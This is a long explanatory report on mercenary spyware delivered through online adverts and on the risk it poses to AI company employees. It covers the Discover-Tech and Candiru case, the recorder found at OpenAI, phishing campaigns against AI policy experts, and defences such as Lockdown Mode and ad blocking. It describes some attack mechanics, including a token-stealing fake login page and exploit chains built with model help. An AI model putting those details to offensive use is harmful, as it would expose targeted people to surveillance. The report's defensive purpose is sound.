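Citizen Lab found no evidence that Discover-Tech did any legitimate advertising, and thinks its main purpose was to connect spyware vendors with the advertising market. Unlike the infections, this is an inference, but the researchers had unusually good material for it because Discover-Tech had left the source code of Controlium exposed on the internet, along with login records and nearly four billion records of its bids. Discover-Tech and Candiru did not answer Citizen Lab's questions.

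Google and IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor since 2020. They took it off their lists in October 2026, and Google said it had blocked the firm for systematically breaking its rules. Several other advertising companies also cut it off. Discover-Tech can no longer buy through those companies under its own name, but the data it has already collected remains wherever it was sent.

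Some of that data may help with other kinds of attack. Cybernews' *Al Jazeera journalists targeted by spyware through online ads* describes a separate group, which the researchers call Dark Cartographer, that used Discover-Tech's systems to link advertising identifiers to phone numbers. In the attack on German politicians and officials in October 2026, the attackers reportedly needed only a phone number.

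### From billions of bids to 45 infections

The exposed records cover March to June 2026. In those four months Discover-Tech made 3.77 billion bids and won about 442 million auctions, or roughly one in nine. Its adverts appeared on more than 120,000 websites, including those of the BBC and the New York Times, and in more than 70,000 apps.

| What the researchers counted | Number | What it establishes |
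|---|---|---|
| Bids, March to June 2026 | 3.77 billion | Discover-Tech received details of a device and offered to pay for an advert |
| Auctions won in the same months | About 442 million | Discover-Tech could send an advert to the device |
| Devices that the adverts directed to Candiru's servers | Millions | Candiru could learn about the device |
| Devices at Al Jazeera, 2024 and 2025 | At least 45 | Candiru's spyware infected the device |

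The infections happened before the period that the bidding records cover, so dividing 45 by 442 million does not give an infection rate. Al Jazeera is the only organisation named as having supplied the logs needed to confirm infections. The number of victims could be far higher than 45, and nothing published so far allows an estimate.

Confiant's co-founder Jerome Dangu told Reuters that Discover-Tech was sending out at least 10 million adverts a day, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli company used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*. The exposed records show a lower average of about 3.6 million a day. They may contain only part of the firm's business, or Confiant may have measured a busier period. Confiant said that the adverts it could tie to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total.

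The purpose of sending millions of devices to Candiru's servers is less certain. Citizen Lab infers that Candiru was profiling them, which makes sense because an operator has to find the right device before attacking it. Many of the devices' owners were probably of no interest to any operator. Daily Sabah reports that investigators saw connections in nine countries, with 56 per cent of the activity in Belgium, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Belgium hosts NATO and the main European Union institutions, which may explain its share, but the figures do not show whom the operators wanted to target.

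### Adverts on the chipmakers' networks

Reuters reported that Discover-Tech's adverts had appeared on the networks of Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and Sandisk. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising the Financial Times, also names the chip designer Arm and the defence contractor Raytheon. The adverts also reached networks at the Pentagon, NATO, the European Commission and the International Criminal Court.

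Researchers traced the whole path from advert to spyware at Al Jazeera, but at Nvidia and Arm they reported only that adverts had appeared. Engadget's *CitizenLab details new spyware triggered by online advertising* groups people at all three companies as targets of the technology, which the evidence does not support. Citizen Lab says that devices on sensitive networks displayed the adverts, and Smalley notes that its report did not say how many officials' devices the attackers had compromised. ConsumerAffairs adds that the researchers did not establish that all the devices reached were infected.

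A company's appearance in the advertising records is weak evidence that it was targeted. As a rough calculation, if Discover-Tech had spread its 442 million adverts evenly among the world's roughly 6 billion internet users, a company with 30,000 employees would have received about 2,200 of them in four months. If only one in a hundred of those had loaded on the company's own network, its network would still have received 22. The real distribution was far from even. Confiant found, for example, that Discover-Tech served nearly 2 per cent of all digital adverts in the Palestinian territories. But an operation of this size would still reach most large companies without targeting them.

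The network's name also does not reliably show where a person works. A visitor using the office Wi-Fi appears under the company's address, and an engineer working from home usually appears under an internet provider's. Some of the adverts counted for Nvidia may therefore have reached people who do not work there, and the count probably misses many employees.

The appearances could still be harmful, because Discover-Tech could record that a particular device was in use at a chip company and perhaps recognise it again elsewhere. That would have given a customer a starting point for later attacking one of the company's engineers. The adverts also gave that customer a way to deliver the attack, which is why Citizen Lab's Bill Marczak advised potential targets to block all adverts.

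Bidding records could suggest that an operator was interested in the chipmakers if they showed Discover-Tech bidding unusually often, or offering unusually high prices, for devices on their networks. Company logs could do the same if they showed devices going on to contact Candiru's servers, as they did at Al Jazeera. The press accounts mention no such finding for Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron or Sandisk, and none of the four is reported to have shared its logs. The companies could search their own records, if they have kept them, for the domains and servers that the researchers identified.

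### Whether the data name an AI company

None of the networks named in these press accounts belongs to a company known mainly for developing AI models. Nvidia comes closest, because it designs most of the chips that AI companies use and also releases its own models. The accounts often mention Google, but as the owner of an advertising exchange rather than as one of the networks where the adverts appeared.

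The absence of AI companies from the published names is poor evidence that they escaped. Those names are examples from a longer list, and journalists naturally picked armies, international courts and famous chipmakers. By the same rough calculation, a company with 5,000 employees would have received about 370 of the adverts, so it would be surprising if nobody at a leading AI company had seen one. Many of the adverts would have loaded at home or on a mobile connection, where the IP address does not identify the employer, so an AI company could be missing from the list of networks even if hundreds of its employees had seen them.

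Advertising can also deliver attacks with no known link to mercenary spyware. In November 2026 Confiant described MoldyRoost, an advertising operation built to deliver iPhone exploits. Unlike the adverts at Al Jazeera, MoldyRoost's adverts attack a phone only if it opens the page they lead to and runs vulnerable software.

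## What the evidence implies for AI company staff

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone infecting, or trying to infect, an AI company employee's device with mercenary spyware. The closest incidents on record are the Discover-Tech adverts on Nvidia's network and iVerify's disputed crash findings, which the news agency AP presented as the sign of a sophisticated attack. But spies and thieves have targeted AI companies in other ways, and those incidents give some idea of who wants their staff's knowledge and how they try to get it.

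### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

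Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and relations with governments, and they met government officials there around the time the device was planted. Prosecutors say that Alfozan frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a Saudi AI initiative. He was about to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

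This does not establish that he was working for Saudi Arabia. A job offer from home is not evidence of spying, and an employee might record executives for his own reasons. Some of the coverage goes further than the court papers. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports an allegation that the Saudi government paid for his wife's flight out of the country. CBS reports that a Saudi military official bought the tickets, which could have been a private favour. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* describes a filing that alleges only that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with that government.

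In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, but an engineer's computer would normally contain some.

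The recordings matter for other AI companies whatever his motive was. Investigators found 540 on one of his devices, and dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI. Engadget reports that those meetings took place throughout September, but the recorder behind the television was installed only at the end of the month. Most of the recordings were therefore probably made some other way, and prosecutors say his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder. If they are right, somebody recorded conversations inside a leading AI company for weeks before anyone noticed. Spyware such as Predator could do the same through the phone of anyone in the room, without anyone entering the building to plant or retrieve a device.

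OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

### Phishing, theft and recruitment

Attackers have already targeted AI company staff with phishing, which means tricking someone into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described an email sent to fewer than ten people connected with a leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender pretended to be a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached a malicious file (Axios, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, 2024). That October OpenAI disclosed that a group with apparent ties to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and written to its employees (Fiegerman, *OpenAI says China-linked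 group tried to phish its employees*, 2024). Both were probably part of one campaign, since the pretext was the same and ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* lists OpenAI employees among the targets of the group Proofpoint had found.

In 2026 another group that Proofpoint links to China, TA419, targeted people who study AI policy. In February it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited people to join a nonexistent committee. The targets that Proofpoint described worked outside the AI companies and numbered fewer than ten, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. One of them, former White House official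 Alex Engler, thought the email was slightly off and checked with others in the field.

The July emails also show how little an attacker needs to spend. The first message contained no link, so a filter had nothing to catch. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake document-sharing page, which displayed a convincing fake login window. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft and was designed to copy the login token that came back. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) notes that the fake window came from an open-source tool. A zero-click phone exploit might give an attacker access to the same victim's email, but at far greater cost.

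Other thieves have gone through the AI companies' suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* describes a wave of attacks on software that the industry uses. The attackers put backdoors on developers' computers, and hackers auctioned private data stolen from Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data. Google tied one of the largest attacks to North Korea.

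Insiders have done the best-proven damage. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI and giving it to China. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced to 42 months in prison. Both cases appear in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article on how AI companies train their staff to recognise spies. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case the cleaners are compromised. Its training also includes a hypothetical spy who befriends an employee at a playground.

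Little evidence supports estimates of how many spies are already inside the companies. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as 90 per cent certain that spies have infiltrated the big AI companies. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but neither man offered evidence for his number.

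None of these incidents is known to have involved a hacked phone. That is weaker evidence against phone hacking than it seems, because a zero-click implant may leave almost no trace, while a suspicious email stays in the inbox and a recorder stays behind the television until somebody finds it. Any list of known incidents will therefore overrepresent methods that are easy to notice.

### What the security plans assume

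Most people judge AI companies' defences by *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from RAND, an American research organisation. The study calls the weights an AI developer's "crown jewels", identifies 38 ways of getting at them and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

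*Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the nine categories into which RAND sorted the 38 methods. Two of these categories would cover the main steps of a spyware attack on an employee. The first, running unauthorised code, includes the use of individual zero-days, which is how an implant gets onto a phone. The second, compromising existing credentials, is what the attackers would do next, using the passwords and login codes they found there. In a security plan built around protecting model weights, then, a phone matters mainly as a way into the company's systems.

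The commercial market makes it harder to rank attackers by their resources. A government with no hackers of its own can buy a zero-click tool it could never have built, so a government that is otherwise weak may still be able to break into an employee's phone. Coruna spread even further, from a surveillance company's customer to criminals within a year. A company that prepares its staff only for spies from China or Russia leaves out most of the governments that buy mercenary spyware.

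A Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three of RAND's five security levels. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), that suggests they can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level three.

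According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also said that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. A security service with a zero-click tool fits the second category, so Anthropic's account implies that it cannot reliably stop this kind of attacker. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of defence, including AI tools, but did not specify which attackers those layers should keep out.

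Anthropic has since delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, a spokesperson said in an article by the Israeli news site Ynet. It also restricted the use of computers for development work. Rosen wants AI companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains better and limit what each employee can access.

These steps mostly protect the weights and the computers that hold them. The published accounts of the ratings mention neither staff phones nor commercial spyware, so a good rating would be weak evidence that a company protects its employees' phones from spyware. A company could disconnect its weights from every outside network and still have a research plan stolen by spyware on the phone of an employee who discussed it over Signal. Of Rosen's three measures, only limits on employees' access would help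 with that, because fewer people would know the plan.

A later RAND report examines how the American government could get AI developers to meet security standards. It draws on nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concludes that such a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the AI companies should be "required to do a lot more". Until somebody imposes such requirements, each company decides for itself whether its security plan covers engineers' personal phones.

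### What a phone could give away

A state that wanted a leading model's weights would use an employee's phone to get into the company's systems, since the weights would not fit on the phone and should not be stored there anyway. An implant could copy saved passwords, login codes, and the contents of email and chat accounts. How much these would help an attacker reach the weights depends on what else the company requires before granting access.

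Plans are easier to steal because employees carry them around on their phones. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone contained pictures of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential. His case is unusual, but plenty of people innocently photograph a slide or a whiteboard to look at later. Chat messages may be even more useful. They can show which experiments failed, who is thinking of leaving, and what a company would accept in a negotiation, which a government negotiating with it would like to know in advance.

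Watt told the Wall Street Journal that spies may also look for personal secrets they can use to exploit or blackmail someone. A phone is probably the best place to find an affair, a debt, an illness or a visa problem. An attacker who found one might use it to get continuing help from the employee, which is more useful than one copy of the phone's contents. Nobody has publicly documented such a case at an AI company.

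Some work could leak through conversation alone, such as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies have told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

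A finding of this kind is tiny compared with a set of weights, and its central idea might fit into a few messages or ten minutes of talk near a microphone. Even a hint about which system is weak could save another country's mathematicians a great deal of searching. The companies intend to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, and the secret will lose value as others do the same. It will still have some value, because new standards don't protect messages that have already been collected. According to ProtoThema, intelligence agencies may be storing encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Nothing public suggests that anyone has tried to steal the findings, or that staff discussed them on their phones.

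### The chance of at least one infected phone

A company's security team might reasonably ask how likely it is that at least one employee's phone has spyware on it. Let *p* be the chance that any given phone is infected and *n* the number of phones. One phone is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the phones are independent of each other, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is infected is

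1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a company with 2,000 employees and one phone each, the answer could be almost anything.

| Assumed rate (*p*) | Where the rate comes from | Expected infected phones among 2,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per 1,000 | iVerify's published figure for Pegasus in two rounds of scans | 3 | 95% |
| 0.9 per 1,000 | The same scans, averaged correctly | 1.8 | 83% |
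| 1 in 6,000 | A rough figure for mercenary spyware on business phones in 2026 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | The leaked Pegasus list, spread over everyone with a phone | 0.02 | 2% |

The last rate is very crude because it treats every number on one vendor's list as an infection. If about five billion people have mobile phones, the list's 50,000 numbers amount to one for every 100,000 phone owners.

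Nobody has published an infection rate for any AI company, so the 95 per cent and 2 per cent figures both depend on assumed infection rates. The first two rates come from iVerify's volunteers and are probably too high for an ordinary workforce, while the world average is probably too low for people whose secrets interest governments. The company is as likely as not to have an infected phone if the rate is about one in 2,900, which is well within this range.

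A company could avoid the volunteer problem by scanning every employee's phone, but the result would still be imprecise. If it scanned all 2,000 phones and found no infections, it could exclude only rates above about 1.5 per 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The table implies that, at that rate, a scan would still find nothing 5 per cent of the time. If the scanner missed half of all infections, the limit would rise to about 3 per 1,000. Several companies would have to pool their results to get a useful number.

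The formula also treats infections as independent, but cases in which attackers targeted a workplace suggest they are not. The attackers who entered Kaspersky infected the phones of several dozen people. Suppose companies had three infected phones on average, as in the first row, but infections always came in groups of ten. Companies would then suffer 0.3 attacks on average, and the chance of a company having any infected phones would drop from 95 per cent to about 26 per cent. Each company attacked would have at least ten infected phones.

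Averages also hide differences between employees. In a company of 2,000, for example, 20 people might know something a government badly wants and each run a 1 in 100 risk of infection, while the other 1,980 each run a risk of 1 in 100,000. With these invented numbers, the chance of at least one infection would be about 18 per cent among the 20 and about 2 per cent among everyone else. Identifying the 20 would be a better use of a security team's time than debating the average.

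The lack of public cases is weak evidence about the infection rate. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 people and 1.5 per 1,000 have infected phones, which makes 30 infections. If one infection in five became public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in 800. If one in 20 became public, the chance would be about 21 per cent. So the lack of public cases is evidence against a high rate only if victims usually discover the infection and talk about it, which is doubtful.

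### Reasons to expect more attacks

The secrets AI company staff hold have become much more valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to seek valuations of more than $1 trillion when they go public, and Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told the Wall Street Journal that so much value in a few companies makes them bigger targets. What some engineers know may now be valuable enough to justify using a tool that seemed too expensive to use on a software engineer in 2020.

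AI companies also employ many people from abroad. This probably matters more for mercenary spyware than for other kinds of spying, because the governments that buy it have often used it on their own citizens, including some who had left the country. For example, a Saudi dissident who works on language models may interest the Saudi authorities for political reasons. Spyware on the dissident's phone would also copy the employer's messages, and the government might then find a use for them. Meta ran the same risk while Predator was on Seaford's phone.

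Staff with family abroad are also exposed through their relatives, as the attack on Elies Campo's parents showed. Parents, partners and old friends hear about an engineer's work and travel.

Travel exposes staff to more spyware customers, because a government can get help from mobile operators and internet providers in its own country but seldom in California. An executive who flies in to negotiate a data centre deal may spend several days on networks that the other party controls. Using a local SIM card would also remove the protection of NSO's limit on targeting American numbers.

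AI companies are now in conflict with spyware vendors. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude by groups that include commercial spyware vendors. This conflict gives the vendors the same possible motive to spy on AI companies that Cytrox had to spy on Meta, though no evidence shows that any vendor has attacked an AI company for this reason.

Spyware vendors' use of AI could also increase the risk to staff. If models help vendors find flaws in phones, exploits may become cheaper, and customers will have less reason to save them for presidents and generals. AI companies could add to the risk as they improve their own defences, because once model weights are harder to reach over the network, attackers have more reason to target the people who work with them.

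### Reasons to expect fewer

Most attackers can try cheaper methods before mercenary spyware. TA419 needed some web domains and a free tool. The former Google engineer already had access to the files he took. According to prosecutors, an employee built the recorder at OpenAI after using a chatbot to research how. AI companies have hired thousands of people quickly, and Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that detects insider threats, questions whether they can manage the insider risk as quickly. Nahum has a product to sell, but the convictions in the Google and Twitter cases support his general point.

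Spies can sometimes intercept phone conversations without touching the phone. In December 2024, American authorities warned of a large Chinese campaign against telecommunications networks. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of the House Intelligence Committee, told AP that the hackers could listen to calls in real time and read text messages. Encrypted apps would defeat that method, so spyware has an advantage against people who use them, but network interception could still work against people who don't.

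The countries with the strongest interest in American AI are also the least likely to buy spyware. China supplies much of the industry's foreign talent, and Trump administration officials have alleged that some Chinese employees share secrets with Beijing. But Chinese agencies have their own hacking tools, so they don't need to reveal their targets to an Israeli or American-owned vendor. If they used those tools on an AI engineer's phone, the attack would be just as serious for the engineer, but it would not involve mercenary spyware.

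That leaves the usual customers, many of them smaller states that have more to lose because they are on reasonable terms with Washington. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities" when he announced the charge against Alfozan. A Gulf government that wants American chips and partnerships with American AI companies would risk both by hacking an executive, although negotiating for them would also give it a motive.

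Spyware vendors have their own reasons to refuse customers who would target AI companies. Sales rules formally forbid this kind of use, but they have often failed to protect journalists. AI companies may fare better because they have money, lawyers and friends in government. NSO, Paragon and Candiru also now have American owners, who would find it awkward if a customer used their spyware to steal from an American AI company. This argument is much weaker for Intellexa, which kept operating under sanctions.

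The risk of losing the tool, as the attackers who targeted Kaspersky did, may be a stronger deterrent. Like Kaspersky, AI companies have skilled security teams, along with models that can search logs and look for software flaws. But those teams may never receive data from an engineer's personal phone, particularly if it is rarely on the office Wi-Fi.

Most of the reasons to expect fewer attacks apply best to an American employee with an American phone number who rarely travels. They apply much less to an engineer who grew up in a country that buys spyware, has parents there and goes back every summer with a local SIM card. If mercenary spyware turns up at an AI company, such an engineer is more likely than the chief executive to be the first case, and the attack may have started for reasons unrelated to AI.

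## Protective measures and the evidence for them

Lockdown Mode, a free iPhone setting, has the best record of any measure against mercenary spyware. The evidence for other measures is thinner. Nobody can run a randomized trial in which governments attack protected and unprotected phones, so most of that evidence comes from studies of past attacks and researchers' demonstrations.

### Lockdown Mode

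Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, turns off features that attackers have used to get into phones. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, Messages blocks most types of attachment and makes links unavailable, and FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days. Safari blocks some complex web technologies, and the phone no longer automatically joins insecure Wi-Fi networks.

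In March 2026 an Apple spokesperson said the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" against a device in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' headline, *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026), goes further, since Apple spoke only of attacks it knew about. Amnesty had not found a successful attack either, and Citizen Lab had seen Lockdown Mode block two attacks.

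Two blocked attacks are weak evidence on their own. Even if attackers got past Lockdown Mode half the time, two attempts would both fail one time in four. Apple's statement is stronger evidence because the company has detected attacks on users in over 150 countries, but it has not disclosed how many of those users had Lockdown Mode on.

Attackers' code provides some independent evidence that Lockdown Mode protects phones. Google's threat analysts found that the Coruna kit stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, leaving the phone uninfected. Its developers may have been unable to get past Lockdown Mode, or they may have wanted to avoid cautious users who might have their phones examined. The developers' caution probably explains at least part of this behaviour, because the kit also stops when the user is browsing privately, which isn't designed to block exploits.

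In November 2026 the California security company Calif posted a video of an iPhone 18 Pro that it had jailbroken while the phone was in Lockdown Mode. The phone's user had to accept a malicious PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing feature, so this was not a zero-click attack, as BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* points out. Cybernews' *Apple's Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* reports that the phone remained compromised after an update to iOS 27.2. Calif has not published the details of the attack. The video shows that Lockdown Mode can fail, but not that any spyware customer has bypassed it.

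Lockdown Mode does not remove spyware that is already on the phone. In 2023 researchers at Jamf, which makes device management software, showed that spyware could fake the setting, displaying all its usual signs to the owner while continuing to run. Dark Reading's *Apple 'Lockdown Mode' Attack Subverts Key iPhone Security Feature* notes that Apple made this harder in iOS 17. An employee should therefore turn Lockdown Mode on before a risky trip, on a phone that is probably clean.

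Lockdown Mode may also help if officials seize the phone. *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a case in which the FBI could not get into a reporter's iPhone. This is evidence about breaking into a seized phone, which is a different problem from a remote attack.

Lockdown Mode is inconvenient because some websites load slowly or lose their images, and shared albums disappear from the Photos app. Calls and plain texts still work, and the owner can exempt trusted websites and apps from the browsing limits, so BGR exaggerates when it calls the phone "almost completely unusable". Employers also can't enrol a phone in their device management system while Lockdown Mode is on. A phone enrolled beforehand stays managed, so companies should enrol phones first.

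### Memory protection in recent iPhones

Most known spyware attacks exploit errors in how programs use memory, such as the nickname flaw that iVerify described. Apple added a defence called Memory Integrity Enforcement to the iPhone 17 and later models. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. If an attacker makes a program run past the end of its block, or use a block that the phone has since reassigned, the tags don't match. The phone then stops the program and logs the event, so a failed attack may leave a trace.

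Apple's own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that the team tried to rebuild real exploit chains to work on protected phones but failed, even when it swapped in new flaws. The paper shows the results for six of the chains. Apple was testing its own product, but Freedom of the Press Foundation, an outside group that supports journalists, called the system the best thing Apple had done for iPhone security in years. The system is always on and doesn't noticeably affect the phone's use, so the only cost is buying a newer phone.

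Calif has since bypassed Apple's MIE protection several times. In spring 2026, its researchers attacked a Mac with the same kind of protection, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. They found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit needed a program already running on the Mac, so it could be only one part of a remote attack. In October, Calif jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. A week later it jailbroke the new iPhone Duo through Signal and iMessage, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026).

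Apple fixed most of the flaws that month, and nobody has linked Calif's work to a spyware vendor. But vendors can also hire experts and use AI models. Calif wrote that the protection "was never meant to be hacker-proof". The protection makes attacks more expensive, which matters most for employees whom a spyware customer would target only at a low price.

### Android and WhatsApp

Android's Advanced Protection Mode includes a similar memory defence on phones whose hardware supports it. It also blocks apps from outside approved sources, turns off 2G connections and disables a browser feature that speeds up web code but gives attackers more to exploit. It restarts a phone that has been locked for three days, which makes data harder to extract from a seized phone.

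No one appears to have published a record of attacks on phones in this mode comparable to Apple's statement about Lockdown Mode. Apple criticises the memory defence on Google's Pixel phones. Apple is a competitor, but it cites research by others who bypassed the defence.

The most distinctive part of Advanced Protection is Intrusion Logging, which Google launched in May 2026. Once a day, the phone encrypts a record of security events and stores it in the owner's Google account, where Google can't read it. The record covers app installations, unlocking, and the internet addresses that each app contacts. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that the record would include even a brief, invisible visit to an attack site. Amnesty advised Google on the feature's design. At launch, Intrusion Logging worked only on Pixel phones with Android 16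 or later, and the owner has to turn it on before an attack.

In January 2026, WhatsApp added Strict Account Settings, which the company says locks certain account settings at their most restrictive. Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) recommends it for people such as journalists and public figures, but an AI researcher could use it too. It protects mainly against strangers, so it would do little against a message from someone the target knows if that person is hostile or their account has been hacked.

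Calif demonstrated this limit on another app, WeChat, in September 2026. It could take over an account by calling it, even if the victim didn't answer, but only if the caller was already in the victim's contacts. *WeChat Worm Can Hijack Accounts Without Victims Answering Calls* (Paganini, 2026) reports that WeChat's owner, Tencent, has blocked the attack and that the researchers found no sign that real attackers had used it.

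WhatsApp users can also report a suspicious message, which sends the company up to five messages from the conversation. Freedom of the Press Foundation thinks such reports helped WhatsApp trace malicious links to NSO. Reporting takes the user almost no effort and may protect other targets.

### Prompt updates and restarts

Software updates stop attacks that use flaws the maker has fixed. Coruna's exploits, for example, work on iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1 but not on current versions. Updates can't stop attacks that use a zero-day, a flaw the maker has not yet fixed, but they shorten the time a spyware customer can use it.

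Attackers can also study an update to learn what it fixed, then attack people who haven't installed it. Apple told Reuters in June 2026 that it needed to get fixes to customers faster because AI was speeding up the development of hacking tools (quoted in BGR's *iPhone Gets Important iOS 26 Update To Combat AI-Assisted Hacks*).

Old phones are a weak point even for careful owners. On 28 September Apple fixed a flaw that somebody may already have used against "specific targeted individuals". Calif (2026) described it as having a possible zero-click path through WhatsApp. The fix reached the iPhone XS and XR four weeks later. An employee with one of these phones who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed for the first three weeks of October. Keeping phones up to date therefore includes replacing the oldest ones.

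Restarting a device removes spyware that runs only in memory, but NDTV Profit's *iOS 26.2 Alert* describes this as a temporary disruption. In the attack on Kaspersky's staff, for example, the attackers could reinfect a device by sending another invisible message. Frequent restarts still help, because each new infection gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. However, Calif's October jailbreak survived a restart, and according to Tom's Guide's *This iPhone attack can fool you into thinking it's in Lockdown Mode*, an implant can also fake a restart.

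### Adverts, sign-in keys and separate phones

Blocking adverts prevents them from delivering spyware. In October 2026, Citizen Lab urged governments to make ad blocking mandatory on their devices and networks, and to switch off advertising identifiers on government phones. Companies could take both measures. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and security agency, has a security framework called the Essential Eight, whose most basic level already requires browsers to block internet adverts.

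A browser ad blocker alone is not enough. iTnews reported that about 76.7 per cent of Discover-Tech's bids were for adverts inside mobile apps, so a browser blocker could have affected less than a quarter of them. Filtering on the office network covers apps too, but only while the phone is using that network, so protection at home or abroad requires a filter on the phone itself. Filters miss advertising servers that nobody has listed and sometimes break apps and websites. No published study compares infection rates with and without ad blocking, but the mechanism is clear enough to justify such a cheap measure.

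A hardware sign-in key is a small device that proves the user's identity to the genuine website and will not work on an imitation, so it would have defeated a fake login page like TA419's. It does not prevent a phone infection, and an implant might still copy a login token. Companies can limit this damage by making tokens expire quickly and tying them to one device. The drawbacks of hardware keys are modest, namely the price of a spare and some trouble when people lose one.

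Separate phones limit what one infection can expose. An engineer could take a travel phone that holds only the accounts needed for the trip, and leave the usual phone at home. A work phone whose number few people know is also harder to target with attacks that require the number. But spyware on a travel phone can still record through the microphone, and the phone no longer limits exposure once its owner signs in to all their usual accounts on it. People also dislike carrying two phones and tend to go back to using one. The case for separate phones is based on reasoning about past attacks, and there appears to be no published measurement of how well they work.

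Keeping phones out of a sensitive meeting protects the conversation even from an unknown zero-click implant. Kaspersky's investigators took similar precautions when they found their infections. The rule also has to cover watches and laptops. It would not have stopped the recorder behind OpenAI's television, and it fails if somebody later summarises the meeting in a chat message. People are harder to reach for an hour or two, but this is a minor drawback for most meetings about unreleased research.

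### Forensic checks and vanishing traces

A company can have employees' phones examined regularly as well as after a warning. The App Store listing for *Am I Secure?* describes a workplace product for iPhones. The employee creates a diagnostic file, which the product uploads for a mostly automated analysis, and both the employee and the employer receive the results.

Traces of spyware often disappear before anyone looks for them. Amnesty International reports that Android, for example, keeps system messages in a fixed space that fills up quickly, and that it stores only a limited number of crash records.

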